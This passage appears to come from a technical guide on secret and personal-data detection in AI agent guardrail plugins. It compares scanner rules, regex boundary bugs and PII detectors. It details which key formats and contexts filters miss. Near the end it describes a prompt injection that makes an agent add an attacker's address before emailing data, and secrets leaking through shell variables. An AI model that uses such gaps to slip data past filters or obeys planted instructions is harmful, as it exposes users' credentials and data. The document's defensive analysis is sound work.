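Entropy is highest when every character is equally common, and that maximum is log2 of the number of distinct characters. Hexadecimal has only 16, so a hexadecimal key can't exceed log2(16) = 4 bits, however long it is. The harmless identifier therefore scores higher than any hexadecimal key can. A random key of 32 hexadecimal digits averages about 3.6 bits, and some fall below 3.5. The catch-all rules in *Rules Reference* have a threshold of 4.0, which a hexadecimal key reaches only if all 16 digits occur equally often.

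A string's length also limits its entropy. A string of n characters has at most n distinct ones, so its entropy cannot exceed log2(n). With a threshold of 3.5, a string needs at least 12 characters to pass. A Gitleaks contributor, baruchiro (2024), remarked in *fix* that this setting ignores almost all passwords shorter than ten characters, but it actually ignores all passwords shorter than 12.

So no single threshold can separate keys from ordinary identifiers. A threshold high enough to let the identifier through misses every hexadecimal key, and one low enough to catch a six-character password also flags most long words. Setting different thresholds for different alphabets helps with hexadecimal keys but not with short passwords. The formula also ignores character order, so `abcdefghijklmnop` scores exactly 4 bits.

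Zach Rice, who created Gitleaks, proposed a different test in *Rare Not Random*. Language models read text in tokens, chunks that a program called a tokenizer has learned from large amounts of text. Common words become one token, while a random string breaks into many short ones. Rice divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and treats a result below 2.5 as suspicious. The password `mcjrx4` has 2.58 bits of entropy, the maximum for six characters but far below the entropy threshold. It breaks into four tokens, for a ratio of 1.5, so Rice's test flags it. An identifier made of whole words should score well above 2.5.

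Rice compared the two tests on CredData, a labelled collection of secrets and lookalikes from real repositories. Both tests were applied only to strings that had already been extracted, so the figures do not include secrets that the patterns missed.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, cutoff 3.5 | 70.4% | 21.1% |
| Characters per token, cutoff 2.5 | 98.6% | 57.3% |
| Entropy and a filter for ordinary words | 67.1% | 76.6% |
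| Characters per token and the word filter | 95.8% | 80.4% |

Rice picked the 2.5 cutoff after looking at the same data, so the advantage would probably shrink on new text. The test also fails on passphrases and on passwords made of words, such as `password123`. It takes about 12 microseconds per string, compared with 5 for entropy, but no user of an agent would notice the difference.

### Checksums and live checks

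A checksum is a few characters that a provider computes from the rest of the key. The last six characters of GitHub's `ghp_` tokens are a checksum. A filter can recompute it without a network connection and discard dummy values from manuals, which almost never have the correct checksum. The checksum can't show whether the token still works, and most providers don't include one. A filter can also check the internal structure of some formats. A JSON Web Token (JWT), which websites use to keep users logged in, has three encoded parts, and Gitleaks rejects a string of the right shape if those parts contain random characters.

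A live check determines whether a key is valid by trying it. Semgrep explains that a scanner checks a GitHub token by sending it to GitHub's API, which returns status code 200 if the token is valid and 401 if it is not. In *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks*, Rice describes a successor to Gitleaks in which each rule can define its own live check.

Live checks suit repository scanners better than guardrail plugins. The tool call has to wait for the provider's answer, and during an outage the filter gets none. Because providers share key prefixes, the filter may also send a DeepSeek key to OpenAI, which is itself a small leak. Some keys have no check available, including SendGrid's, according to GitGuardian, and no public service can verify an internal token like ClawGuardian's sample. A plugin can reasonably block the call first and run a live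 check afterwards to decide which alerts require replacing a key. Some products instead use a language model to judge the candidates.

### Where a key begins and ends

A rule also has to detect where a key starts and ends. Most rule authors use `\b`, the word boundary, which matches the position between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and either a non-word character or the start or end of the text. The rule `\bsk_12345\b` therefore matches `"sk_12345"` but not `ask_12345`.

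The anchor is meant to prevent false alarms from long encoded strings that happen to contain text matching a key's pattern. GitLab's *Add word boundaries to Meta tokens* describes a set of rules that lacked such anchors and substantially increased false positives. In a code comment for TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, ankushgoel27 (2024) instructs rule authors to surround the key with boundary characters for the same reason.

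Semgrep searched GitHub for keys that scanners miss because of these anchors and found hundreds of live ones. In some cases people had pasted a token into the middle of a word or joined two tokens together. In others a program had added extra characters. Coloured terminal output puts codes such as `[32m` directly before the text, so a word character, `m`, touches the token. A line break written as `\n` or a space written as `%20` in a web address has the same effect. None of the scanners Semgrep tried caught the GitHub tokens. Semgrep sells a competing product, but its examples are easy to reproduce.

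Tool calls travel as JSON, which writes a line break as `\n`. In the raw JSON, a token that starts a new line therefore comes right after the letter n, and a pattern that begins with a word-boundary anchor (`\b`) misses it. A plugin should decode the arguments before scanning them and strip colour codes from tool results. For long, distinctive formats such as `ghp_` followed by 36 characters, Semgrep recommends dropping the anchors.

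### When the last character is a hyphen

The other end of the key has a less obvious problem. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (September 2026), Mishra measured how much the surrounding text affects detection. Mishra mainly tested the scanner in GitHub Autopilot, an open-source application. The scanner has 43 rules and an entropy fallback, which flags random-looking strings in quotation marks that no rule has matched. Mishra tested 24 of the rules, leaving out 7 for fixed structures, such as the header of a private key, and 12 that need a keyword.

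A program generated keys from each rule's regular expression, so every key was one its rule was meant to catch. It placed the keys in 12 contexts, with 120 samples for each combination of rule and context. Ten contexts were ordinary positions in code and configuration, such as a quoted value, a line in a `.env` file, a function argument or part of a web address. In the other two, the key ended in an underscore or a hyphen, for the rules that allow it. A detection counted only if the key's own rule fired.

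An early version of the test stored the keys in a variable named `SECRET`, and every rule appeared perfect because the name itself triggered the scanner's generic keyword rules. Mishra then renamed the variable `cfg_value`. Fake secrets used to test a plugin should have similarly neutral names.

The right rule fired for at least 99.76% of samples in each of the ten ordinary contexts, and for all of those ending in an underscore. For keys ending in a hyphen, the rate fell to 0.5233. That figure is an average over the five rules that allow a final hyphen, and it combines two very different results:

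| Rule | Length of the last part | Own rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| SendGrid API key | exactly 43 | 0% |
| Google Cloud API key | exactly 35 | 0% |
| OpenAI API key (new) | 50 or more | 84.2% |
| JSON Web Token | 10 or more | 88.3% |
| Google OAuth token | 68 or more | 89.2% |

All five rules end in `\b`, which can make them miss valid keys. For example, the simplified rule `\bX[a-zA-Z0-9_-]{10}\b` is meant to match an X followed by ten characters, but it misses the valid key in `"X123456789-"` because `\b` doesn't match between a hyphen and a quotation mark.

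1. The opening quotation mark is not a word character and the X is one, so the first `\b` succeeds.
2. The bracketed part takes exactly ten characters, `123456789-`.
3. The final `\b` tests the position between the hyphen and the closing quotation mark. Neither is a word character, so there is no boundary.
4. The length is fixed at ten, so the pattern cannot match a shorter string, and the rule fails.

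If the rule has `{5,}`, meaning five or more, instead of `{10}`, the regular expression engine can drop the hyphen from the match and try again. It then finds a boundary between the 9 and the hyphen and matches `X123456789`. The rule fires, but the match is one character short. The retry fails if the key is already at the minimum length. Mishra repeated the test ten times with different random samples, and the two fixed-length rules scored zero every time. The other three scored between 92.5% and 98.3%. In the main run, all three scored below 92.5%, by more than chance would easily explain, so their main-run figures are less precise than the decimals suggest.

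A truncated match does little harm in a plugin that blocks or redacts. It matters more when a scanner tests whether a key still works, because the provider rejects the shortened key and the scanner reports the working key as invalid.

The fallback caught some of the keys that the rules missed. It caught every Google Cloud key but reported them as medium severity instead of high. In a plugin like ClawGuardian, where severity determines the action, this would let the key through with only a warning in the log. The fallback's pattern does not allow dots, which SendGrid keys, Google OAuth tokens and JSON Web Tokens all contain, so when the rules for these failed, the scanner reported nothing. Of the 600 keys ending in a hyphen, the scanner missed 147 entirely.

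The rule misses SendGrid keys that end in a hyphen, but few real keys do. If the last character is drawn at random from 64 possibilities, one key in 64 ends that way. GitGuardian finds about 50 SendGrid keys per million code commits, so the rule would miss less than one key per million commits, on average.

Even Mishra's figure of one in 64 may be too high. It assumes a uniformly random last character, and the study did not check that assumption against keys that SendGrid had issued. Mishra points out that the most common kind of JSON Web Token, signed with the HS256 method, can't end in a hyphen. Its signature is 32 bytes, or 256 bits, and each base64 character carries 6 bits. The first 42 characters carry 252 bits and leave 4 for the 43rd, so only 16 final characters are possible, and the hyphen is not one of them. The last part of a SendGrid key is also 43 characters long. If SendGrid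 generates it from 32 random bytes, it can't end in a hyphen either. GitGuardian's sample key is consistent with this, but a single key is weak evidence.

Rule maintainers had already run into the fault. In *Fix broken regular expressions causing false negatives*, Cohen repaired GitLab rules that missed values ending in a hyphen and removed a test that had been failing 20 to 27% of the time. A test would fail about that often if each run used 14 to 20 random keys, each with a 1 in 64 chance of ending in a hyphen. GitLab's *gitleaks.toml* (2024) dates the repair to 2 July 2024. Semgrep reported in 2025 that some scanners missed NVIDIA keys for the same reason. GitLab's guide for rule authors still describes `\b` as matching a character, although `\b` matches a position.

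### Repairing the rule

Mishra tried two replacements for the final `\b`. Both are lookaheads, which check the next character without including it in the match.

The pattern `(?=[^\w-]|$)` matches only at the end of the text or before a character that is neither a word character nor a hyphen. It fixed all five rules. Mishra then tested keys that end in a letter or digit and are followed by a hyphen, as in `KEY-suffix`, which the original rules had handled correctly. The SendGrid and Google Cloud rules now missed all of them because the new pattern doesn't allow a hyphen after the key. The three rules with a flexible length still fired.

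The pattern `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])` requires only that the next character is not a word character. It passed both tests, and Mishra recommends it. Neither replacement added a false positive on real code. The tests did not cover a fixed-length key that ends in a hyphen and is followed directly by a letter, which the old `\b` matched and the recommended pattern does not.

A plugin written in JavaScript or Python can use this repair unchanged. Gitleaks can't, because its regular expression engine has no lookaheads, according to a comment in a configuration file hosted by Leipzig University. GitLab's engine doesn't either. For both, the rule can end in `(?:[^A-Za-z0-9_]|$)`, which also matches the character after the key. The rule's author then has to put parentheses around the key's pattern and have the plugin redact only that part. Otherwise the plugin will delete a quotation mark that follows the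 key and break the command.

### Gitleaks and the characters it accepts

The hyphen problem had also occurred in Gitleaks. In 2024, baruchiro found that a test sometimes failed because some generated keys ended in a hyphen, and proposed replacing `\b` with the project's shared token pattern. That pattern ends with a list of the characters that may follow a key, which fixes the hyphen problem but causes another.

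Mishra ran the same tests on Gitleaks 8.21.2. When a key appeared as a function argument without quotation marks, Gitleaks found only three of the nine types it covers. It caught the two GitHub tokens and the Slack token, whose rules have no such list. It missed every AWS, Google Cloud, npm, Stripe and SendGrid key and every JSON Web Token. Those six rules accept a quotation mark, a backtick, a vertical bar, a semicolon, white space or the end of the text after the key. They reject a comma, a closing bracket of any kind, an ampersand, a slash and a question mark. (Mishra's test also found the colon accepted, although the published list does not contain one.)

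The table shows what the different endings do to a key that is otherwise valid.

| Next character | `\b`, key ends in a letter or digit | `\b`, fixed length, key ends in a hyphen | Gitleaks list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark or space | Match | Miss | Match |
| Comma or `)` | Match | Miss | Miss |
| `&` in a web address | Match | Miss | Miss |
| A letter | Miss | Match | Miss |

This fault is far more serious than the hyphen problem, because it depends on the surrounding text and affects every key of those six types. Keys often leave through tool calls in web addresses like `?key=...&next=1`, where the key is followed by an `&`, which is not on the list. Scanning raw JSON makes the fault worse, because JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a string, and the backslash is not on the list either.

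It is unclear whether a later version fixed this. The old list is still in the test configuration shipped with Gitleaks 8.26.0, which is not the default rule set. The changes listed in GitLab's *chore(deps): update dependency zricethezav/gitleaks to v8.27.2* include new key types and fewer false positives, but no apparent repair. Gitleaks had reached 8.30.1 by July 2026, when INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63728* (2026) reported a separate vulnerability in earlier versions. Rice has moved to Betterleaks, which accepts old Gitleaks configurations, so a copied rule file would still contain the old list. A user can check for the problem in a minute by scanning a fake AWS key twice, once in quotation marks and once as `f(AKIA...)`. Mishra tested the GitHub Autopilot repairs without changing the project's code and did not attempt a repair for Gitleaks.

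### TruffleHog and companion secrets

TruffleHog 3.82.13 handled every context and following character, but it recognised only six of the ten key types in the comparison. Its detection also depended heavily on what else was in the file. An AWS access key ID is useless without its secret access key, and TruffleHog did not report the ID alone but reported it every time the secret key was also present. Across the key types, its detection rate rose from 0.667 for a key alone to 0.833 with a companion and 1.000 with several credentials in one file. In a realistic settings file, the rate was 0.828.

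This makes sense for scanning repositories, where credentials tend to be stored together. But a tool call often contains a single key, and an agent can send the two halves of an AWS credential in separate calls. A plugin that uses TruffleHog's rules will probably get results closer to the lower figure. Mishra ran TruffleHog without its live checks, which might have changed the result.

### False alarms on real code

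The ranking of the three scanners also depended on the text they searched. Mishra first tested them on 700 harmless samples (500 lines of source code and 200 strings built to resemble keys). GitHub Autopilot raised 17 false alarms and the other two raised none. Mishra then scanned 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, where GitHub Autopilot produced the fewest findings, with 0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog.

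All ten of GitHub Autopilot's findings were false positives. Six were the same template for a database address in documentation, three were passwords in sample code, and one was a list of characters from a technical standard. The made-up samples contained many random strings in quotation marks, which trigger the entropy fallback. They contained few of the templates and examples that are common in real repositories.

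Much of the reversal comes from one of the four projects, GitHub Autopilot itself. Its code contains rules and test keys that look like secrets, and its own scanner skips those files. Without that project, GitHub Autopilot raised 10 alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27, so GitHub Autopilot's lead over Gitleaks nearly disappears. The remaining three projects are all Python libraries, and an agent's commands and emails may produce different false alarms.

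Mishra wrote GitHub Autopilot and carried out the study alone. He or she declares this in the paper and reports the scanner's faults in full, but the tested versions of the other scanners date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. Of 400 generated keys, GitHub Autopilot found all, Gitleaks found 80 or 90% depending on how realistic the JSON Web Tokens were, and TruffleHog found 60%. Mishra declines to rank the tools on these numbers. Each scanner found either every key of a given type or none, so the 400 keys amount to only ten independent observations. The largest gap was between GitHub Autopilot and TruffleHog. GitHub Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed, and missed none that TruffleHog found. If two scanners were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

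## Writing patterns that find personal data

A company that issues API keys can give them a prefix that makes them easy to find, but personal data rarely has one. Governments and phone companies didn't choose their number formats to make the numbers easy to find, and the formats vary by country. Names and street addresses have no fixed format.

ClawGuardian detects four types of personal data, all of which have a recognisable format. According to its readme on Pkg Stats, the plugin matches social security numbers with or without dashes, requires card numbers to have 13 to 19 digits and pass a checksum, and validates phone numbers with `libphonenumber-js`. The readme lists no rules for names, street addresses, dates of birth or other countries' identity numbers.

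Covering more countries takes more patterns. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for 13 locales, with separate patterns for numbers such as India's Aadhaar number and Belgium's national number. The patterns overlapped because the same digits can fit several kinds of number. Having a language model choose among the labels raised the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.511 to 0.585. Wrong labels don't matter in a plugin that redacts every type, but in ClawGuardian they can result in a warning instead of a redaction.

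In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) catalogued the forms that 51 types of personal data take in 25 languages. Their 4,127 patterns include dates of birth in seven non-Gregorian calendars, and they don't consider the list exhaustive.

### Card numbers and the Luhn checksum

The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others with the Luhn formula. The formula exists to catch typing errors. To test a number:

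1. Start from the right. Leave the last digit alone, double the one before it, and keep alternating.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add everything up. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10.

Many programs record time as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. For example, the timestamp 1796428812343 stands for 12 seconds past midnight UTC on 5 December 2026.

| Digit | 1 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
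|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The bottom row adds up to 60, so the timestamp passes. Whatever the first 12 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a rule that matches any 13 to 19 digits with a valid checksum flags about a tenth of all millisecond timestamps. If an agent reads a log with 1,000 of them, the plugin will mistake roughly 100 for card numbers.

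Checking the issuer's prefix and the length together keeps a pattern from mistaking millisecond timestamps for card numbers. Visa numbers start with 4 and have 13, 16 or 19 digits, and American Express numbers start with 34 or 37 and have 15. Millisecond timestamps have 13 digits and will start with 1 until 2033, and no issuer has 13-digit cards that start with 1.

The prefix check helps less with random 16-digit numbers, such as some order numbers. About 22% of them have a Visa, Mastercard or Discover prefix, and a tenth of those pass the Luhn checksum, so the rule still flags about 2%. ClawGuardian's readme mentions the checksum but no prefix check. *Output Filtering*, the manual for the ai-tool-guard toolkit, overstates the checksum by describing it as confirming that a match is a real card number.

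Card patterns can also be too narrow. In a tutorial for IBM's agent platform, Azraq and Joubert, in *Implement agent guardrails with watsonx Orchestrate plug-ins*, use this one:

`(\d{4}) (\d{4}) (\d{4}) (\d{4})`

The card-number pattern matches four groups of four digits separated by single spaces. It misses the same number written with hyphens or no separators, and every 15-digit card number. Azraq and Joubert call the pattern basic and suggest extending it. A more reliable rule allows an optional space or hyphen between digits and removes these separators before computing the checksum.

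The tutorial's test number, 1234 5678 9012 3456, would mislead anyone testing a filter that also checks the Luhn sum. The number's sum is 64, which isn't a multiple of 10, so the filter would be right to ignore it. The common test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has a Visa prefix and a valid checksum.

### Social security numbers

A US social security number has no check digit. It consists of a three-digit area number, a two-digit group number and a four-digit serial number, and very few combinations are off limits. According to SSA's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, from the agency that issues the numbers, the area is never 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, the group is never 00, and the serial is never 0000. That leaves 898 areas, 99 groups and 9,999 serials:

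`898 × 99 × 9,999 = 888,931,098`

About 89% of nine-digit strings are possible social security numbers. A rule that matches nine digits without dashes will therefore flag most nine-digit order numbers, invoice numbers and database identifiers, even if it excludes every string that can't be a social security number.

For example, an agent might run `refund --order 482913760`. The order number could also be a Social Security number, because area 482, group 91 and serial 3760 are all allowed. With its default settings, ClawGuardian would probably redact the order number, and the refund would fail.

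Filters could once check Social Security numbers more strictly, because area numbers belonged to particular states and the SSA's records showed which group numbers were in use. The SSA now assigns numbers randomly, so a filter that still uses the old lists will miss newer ones.

The dashed form of a Social Security number, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, produces far fewer false matches than the undashed form, since little else has that shape. For the undashed form, a filter can require a keyword such as "ssn" nearby or in the argument's name, as some rules for API keys do. The filter will then miss bare numbers that are many lines below their column heading.

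### Named-entity recognition

Regular expressions can find only the names on a list, and a list that includes Rose and Will would match many harmless sentences. Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a trained model to mark the people, places and organisations in a text. The program splits the text into tokens, the model labels each token using the words on both sides, and the program joins the labelled tokens into spans.

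OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model of this type that runs on a laptop. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) gives the example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." "Ben" begins a person's name, "Morgan" ends it, "lives" and "at" are outside any span, and "12" begins an address. The model has eight categories, including one for passwords and keys. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a span and for a one-token span. Including the label for ordinary text, there are 33 labels. The program then picks the best sequence of labels that obeys the rules, so an address can't end before it has begun.

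Named-entity recognition (NER) models depend on wording, punctuation and familiar names, and they make mistakes that a regular expression wouldn't. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) reports that spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, marked "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as one person's name because no punctuation separated the name from the title and abbreviation. SpaCy also often mistook places such as "East David" for people.

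### How Presidio combines the two

Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source toolkit, uses both patterns and NER. *Hardening x402* (2026) applies it to the payment requests that agents send and describes how it works. Presidio's analyser passes the text to a set of recognisers. Some use regular expressions to find data such as email addresses and card numbers, and one uses a spaCy model to find names. Each recogniser returns the type of data, its position and a score. Presidio discards results below a minimum score, and a second component replaces the data in the remaining results with placeholders.

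The score that each recogniser assigns is a rough weight, not a probability. A score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are correct, so the user has to set the minimum score by testing on their own data.

Presidio is written in Python, while OpenClaw plugins are written in JavaScript or TypeScript, so a plugin would normally run Presidio as a separate service. When that service is down, the plugin has to either let tool calls through unchecked (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

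### What the evaluations found

In evaluations from 2026, Presidio's overall F1 ranges from 0.14 to 0.82. Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as personal data and as a match.

Zafar and Nowaczyk give the clearest breakdown by type. They filled templates with invented personal data to make 100 tidy English examples and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation and some mixing of languages. They compared Presidio with spaCy alone and with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data. The table shows recall on tidy and then messy text, rounded to whole percentages.

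| Type | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Social security number | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% |
| IP address | 100% / 100% | 100% / 86% |
| Email address | 100% / 95% | 100% / 94% |
| Person | 97% / 95% | 73% / 78% |
| Phone number | 80% / 76% | 100% / 100% |
| Card number | 90% / 70% | 100% / 54% |
| Location | 73% / 46% | 94% / 47% |

Presidio's patterns missed phone numbers with extensions, card numbers with unusual spacing, and email addresses with the punctuation spelled out, as in "john at gmail dot com". Recall on dates of birth was perfect, but the recogniser flags nearly any date and even plain numbers such as "6574". Precision on messy text was 49.2%, and *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 50.78%, for the same reason. A rule for birth dates should require a word such as "born" or "dob" near the date.

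Two of the low scores in the table overstate the danger. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, which the test counts as a miss, but a plugin that redacts both would still have removed them. The software-generated test data also included made-up cities, such as "Salaston", that were new to every model, so recall on real cities would probably be higher. On the other hand, Zafar and Nowaczyk counted any overlap as a match, so a detector that caught half an address got full credit.

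Across all types, Presidio's precision was about 0.75 on both sets, and its recall fell from 0.893 to 0.780. Ordinary numbers can push precision much lower. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had high recall but low precision on tutoring chats, which are full of numbers. Language models whose prompts explained the mathematical context had similar recall and up to 90% fewer false positives.

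Detectors differ even on social security numbers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 documents. Presidio caught 97% of the documents with a social security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. These figures measure only recall, which a looser pattern can raise while also flagging more harmless numbers.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) compares Presidio and Privacy Filter on synthetic data in other languages, counting only exact span matches. The table includes Privacy Filter's precision and recall where Uppala reports them.

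| Text | Presidio F1 | Privacy Filter F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, English | 0.430 | 0.596 | 0.462 | 0.841 |
| Customer support, French | 0.414 | 0.620 | | |
| Customer support, German | 0.367 | 0.601 | | |
| Customer support, Spanish | 0.366 | 0.645 | 0.538 | 0.805 |
| Medical questions, English | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| Financial documents, English | 0.388 | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.490 |

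Privacy Filter does better in every row, but more than half of what it flagged in the English support messages was wrong by the test's standard. The medical figures understate performance because, as OpenAI points out, that dataset labels only the questioner's own details, so a doctor's name counts as a false positive.

Uppala also advises against using Privacy Filter on non-Latin scripts, after it scored an F1 of 0.027 on names in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Farsi. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, its recall was 0.890 in Russian and 0.856 in Arabic. The gap probably has more to do with the texts than the languages. Uppala took the names from encyclopedic text, which is full of public figures, and Privacy Filter's category for names covers only private people. Even in English it scored 0.397 on that data. That is still more than ten times the Ukrainian score, so it may also be weaker on non-Latin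 scripts, and OpenAI itself warns that performance may drop on them.

*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) tested personal-data detectors on human-annotated text in seven languages. Presidio had an F1 score of 61.4 out of 100. GLiNER2-PII, a small model trained to recognise 42 types of personal data (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026, *GLiNER2-PII*), scored 69.1, and Graehl's tagger scored 88.2. Part of that lead comes from training on human-annotated corpora, which raised the tagger's score on this kind of test by about ten points but made essentially no difference on other text. On newly collected text annotated by a language model, the gap was smaller, 79.9 against 72.9. Graehl published the training recipe but not the trained model.

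The lowest scores need the most caution. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets and found that Presidio was the best of eight systems, with an F1 of only 0.1385. But 873 of the 3,383 labelled items were accounting entries such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data, so Presidio should not be expected to flag them. Presidio's F1 on email addresses was 0.13 in this test, while *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for them on two datasets. A difference that large probably comes from how PIIBench lined up the spans.

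Vats and colleagues' benchmark shows a limit of pattern matching. On 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, Presidio scored an F1 of 0.195, Privacy Filter 0.512, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, 0.636. For the most sensitive types, such as health, religion and criminal record, Presidio's recall was 0.07 and Claude's was 0.77. A diagnosis has no fixed format for a pattern to match, and by Jha's count Presidio recognises only 18 types. Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state such facts more plainly than real people do, which would inflate the language models' scores.

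### Values without a sentence around them

All these tests use running text, but an argument in a tool call is often a bare value. OpenAI measured how this affects Privacy Filter, using about 1,200 synthetic English examples in each of three forms. The first had a clue before the value, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", the second had the clue after it, and the third had only the value. The table gives recall for the first and third forms.

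| Type | Value alone | Clue before the value |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Person | 0.885 | 0.994 |
| Account number | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Secret | 0.361 | 0.708 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.894 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.414 |

A plugin that sends such a model only each argument's value will therefore miss most phone numbers. As with API keys, it should send the argument's name along with the value, for example `home_phone: 442 222 47571`. Street addresses are hard to find with or without the name.

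ai-tool-guard, which filters tool results, does not do this. It goes through a result field by field, but it doesn't look at the fields' names, and it lets numbers through unchanged. A social security number that a database returns as the number 482913760, without quotation marks, never reaches the pattern. Custom rules have a further trap. Unless the author adds the `g` flag to a regular expression, the filter replaces only the first match in each string, so in a text with 500 email addresses it would hide one.

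### When the task needs the data

An email always needs an address, though it should seldom contain an API key. A flight booking likewise needs the passenger's name, and a delivery order needs a street address. Blocking these calls can be a mistake even when the filter correctly identifies the text as personal data.

Redacting the whole value makes such a call useless, for the same reasons that redaction corrupts commands and files. Redacting part of it sometimes works. In Azraq and Joubert's tutorial, a user asks an agent to change the billing address for a card and types the full card number. The plugin masks all but the last four digits before the message reaches the model. The user has already signed in, so four digits are enough for the bank's system to pick out the right card. Someone has to find out what each tool requires, though, and partial redaction can't help with an email address,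 which has to be complete.

Reversible placeholders, which KeyClaw uses for secrets, can also keep personal data from the model and still give it to the tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to email Maria Lopez, a placeholder can replace her name in the model's input and be swapped back before the email tool runs.

1. The agent looks her up in the address book. The plugin replaces `maria.lopez@example.com` in the result with `<EMAIL_1>` and stores the pair.
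2. The model writes a call to the email tool with `<EMAIL_1>` as the recipient.
3. The pre-call hook puts the real address back, and the tool sends the message.

The plugin has to use the same placeholder for the same email address throughout, or the model can't tell that two messages come from one person. Presidio can number the items it removes, but it can't replace them with consistent, realistic fakes, as *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes. Fakes read more naturally than `<EMAIL_1>`, but they are riskier in tool calls. If the plugin fails to restore the original address, an email tool will normally reject `<EMAIL_1>` but would send the message to a plausible fake address.

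Placeholders also hide information that the model may need. For example, it can't identify an address as a competitor's or sort customers by city. As with KeyClaw, placeholders don't stop a leak through the tool.

The remaining option is to let some personal data through, for instance with ClawGuardian's allowlist. In ai-tool-guard, a developer can attach different filters to different tools, exempt a type of data with a setting such as `allowedTypes: ["email"]`, or write a filter that depends on the user's role. Exempting the whole email tool is the easiest option but the worst, because it leaves the body of every message unchecked. It is better to exempt only the argument that needs the data, or to check the recipient against a list.

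The table compares these options for two calls, an email to Maria Lopez and a message that sends a customer list to a stranger. It assumes that the filter detects everything in the list.

| Option | Email to Maria Lopez | Customer list to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Redact all personal data | Fails, with no recipient | Fails |
| Reversible placeholders | Goes out | Goes out with the real data |
| Exempt the email tool | Goes out | Goes out |
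| Exempt only the `to` argument | Goes out | Goes out without the data |
| Allow only listed recipients | Goes out if she is on the list | Blocked |

Exempting the `to` argument from filtering is a good default for tools with separate arguments. It doesn't work for the shell, where the recipient and the message are parts of one command. Even with the exemption, the filter blanks out contact details that the user wanted in the body, such as a colleague's phone number. To allow for this, a custom filter can count phone numbers and let one or two through but stop fifty.

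A list of approved recipients gives the firmest control, provided the agent can't edit it. If the list is the user's address book and the agent has a tool for adding contacts, an attacker can plant instructions that make the agent add the attacker's address before sending. A list also doesn't help with an address the user has never written to before, so a person or program has to judge whether that destination makes sense. Few tasks require social security or card numbers in an email, so a filter can keep blocking them for every recipient.

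## Leaks that leave nothing to match, and how to prevent them

A filter can recognise a secret only if the secret appears in the text it reads. Suppose the plugin has blocked the `curl` command containing the internal token, and the agent follows the advice in the refusal and writes this instead:

```
curl -d token=$STATUS_TOKEN https://status.example.com/report
```

The shell replaces `$STATUS_TOKEN` with the token when the command runs, after the pre-call hook has finished, so the filter reads only the variable's name. This helps the user because the token stays out of the model's context and the transcript. But the same command with a stranger's address would send the token to that stranger, and a pattern for tokens wouldn't match that command either.

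### What the filter would need to know

Better patterns can't fix any of the leaks in this table.

| Leak | What the filter reads | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in a variable or file | The variable's name or the file's path | What the variable or file holds, and who may receive it |
| Password with no set format | An ordinary word or string | The actual password |
| Confidential code or plans | Ordinary code or prose | Whether the text is public, and who may receive it |
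| Data in a changed form | Text unlike the original | What the original was |

A rule that flagged every variable with `TOKEN` in its name would also stop the correct command above. The agent may also have access to secrets that nobody meant to give it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how an agent started from a terminal inherits keys such as `$GH_TOKEN` from the user's shell settings. Any command the agent runs can read these keys, even though the agent never reads them itself.

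Add-on skills have the same access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%. Of the 1,371 issues attributed to careless code, 1,007 were debugging output. A script prints a credential to the terminal, and the agent software passes everything the script prints to the model. The call that started the script contains no secret, so only a filter on tool results has a chance of catching the leak.

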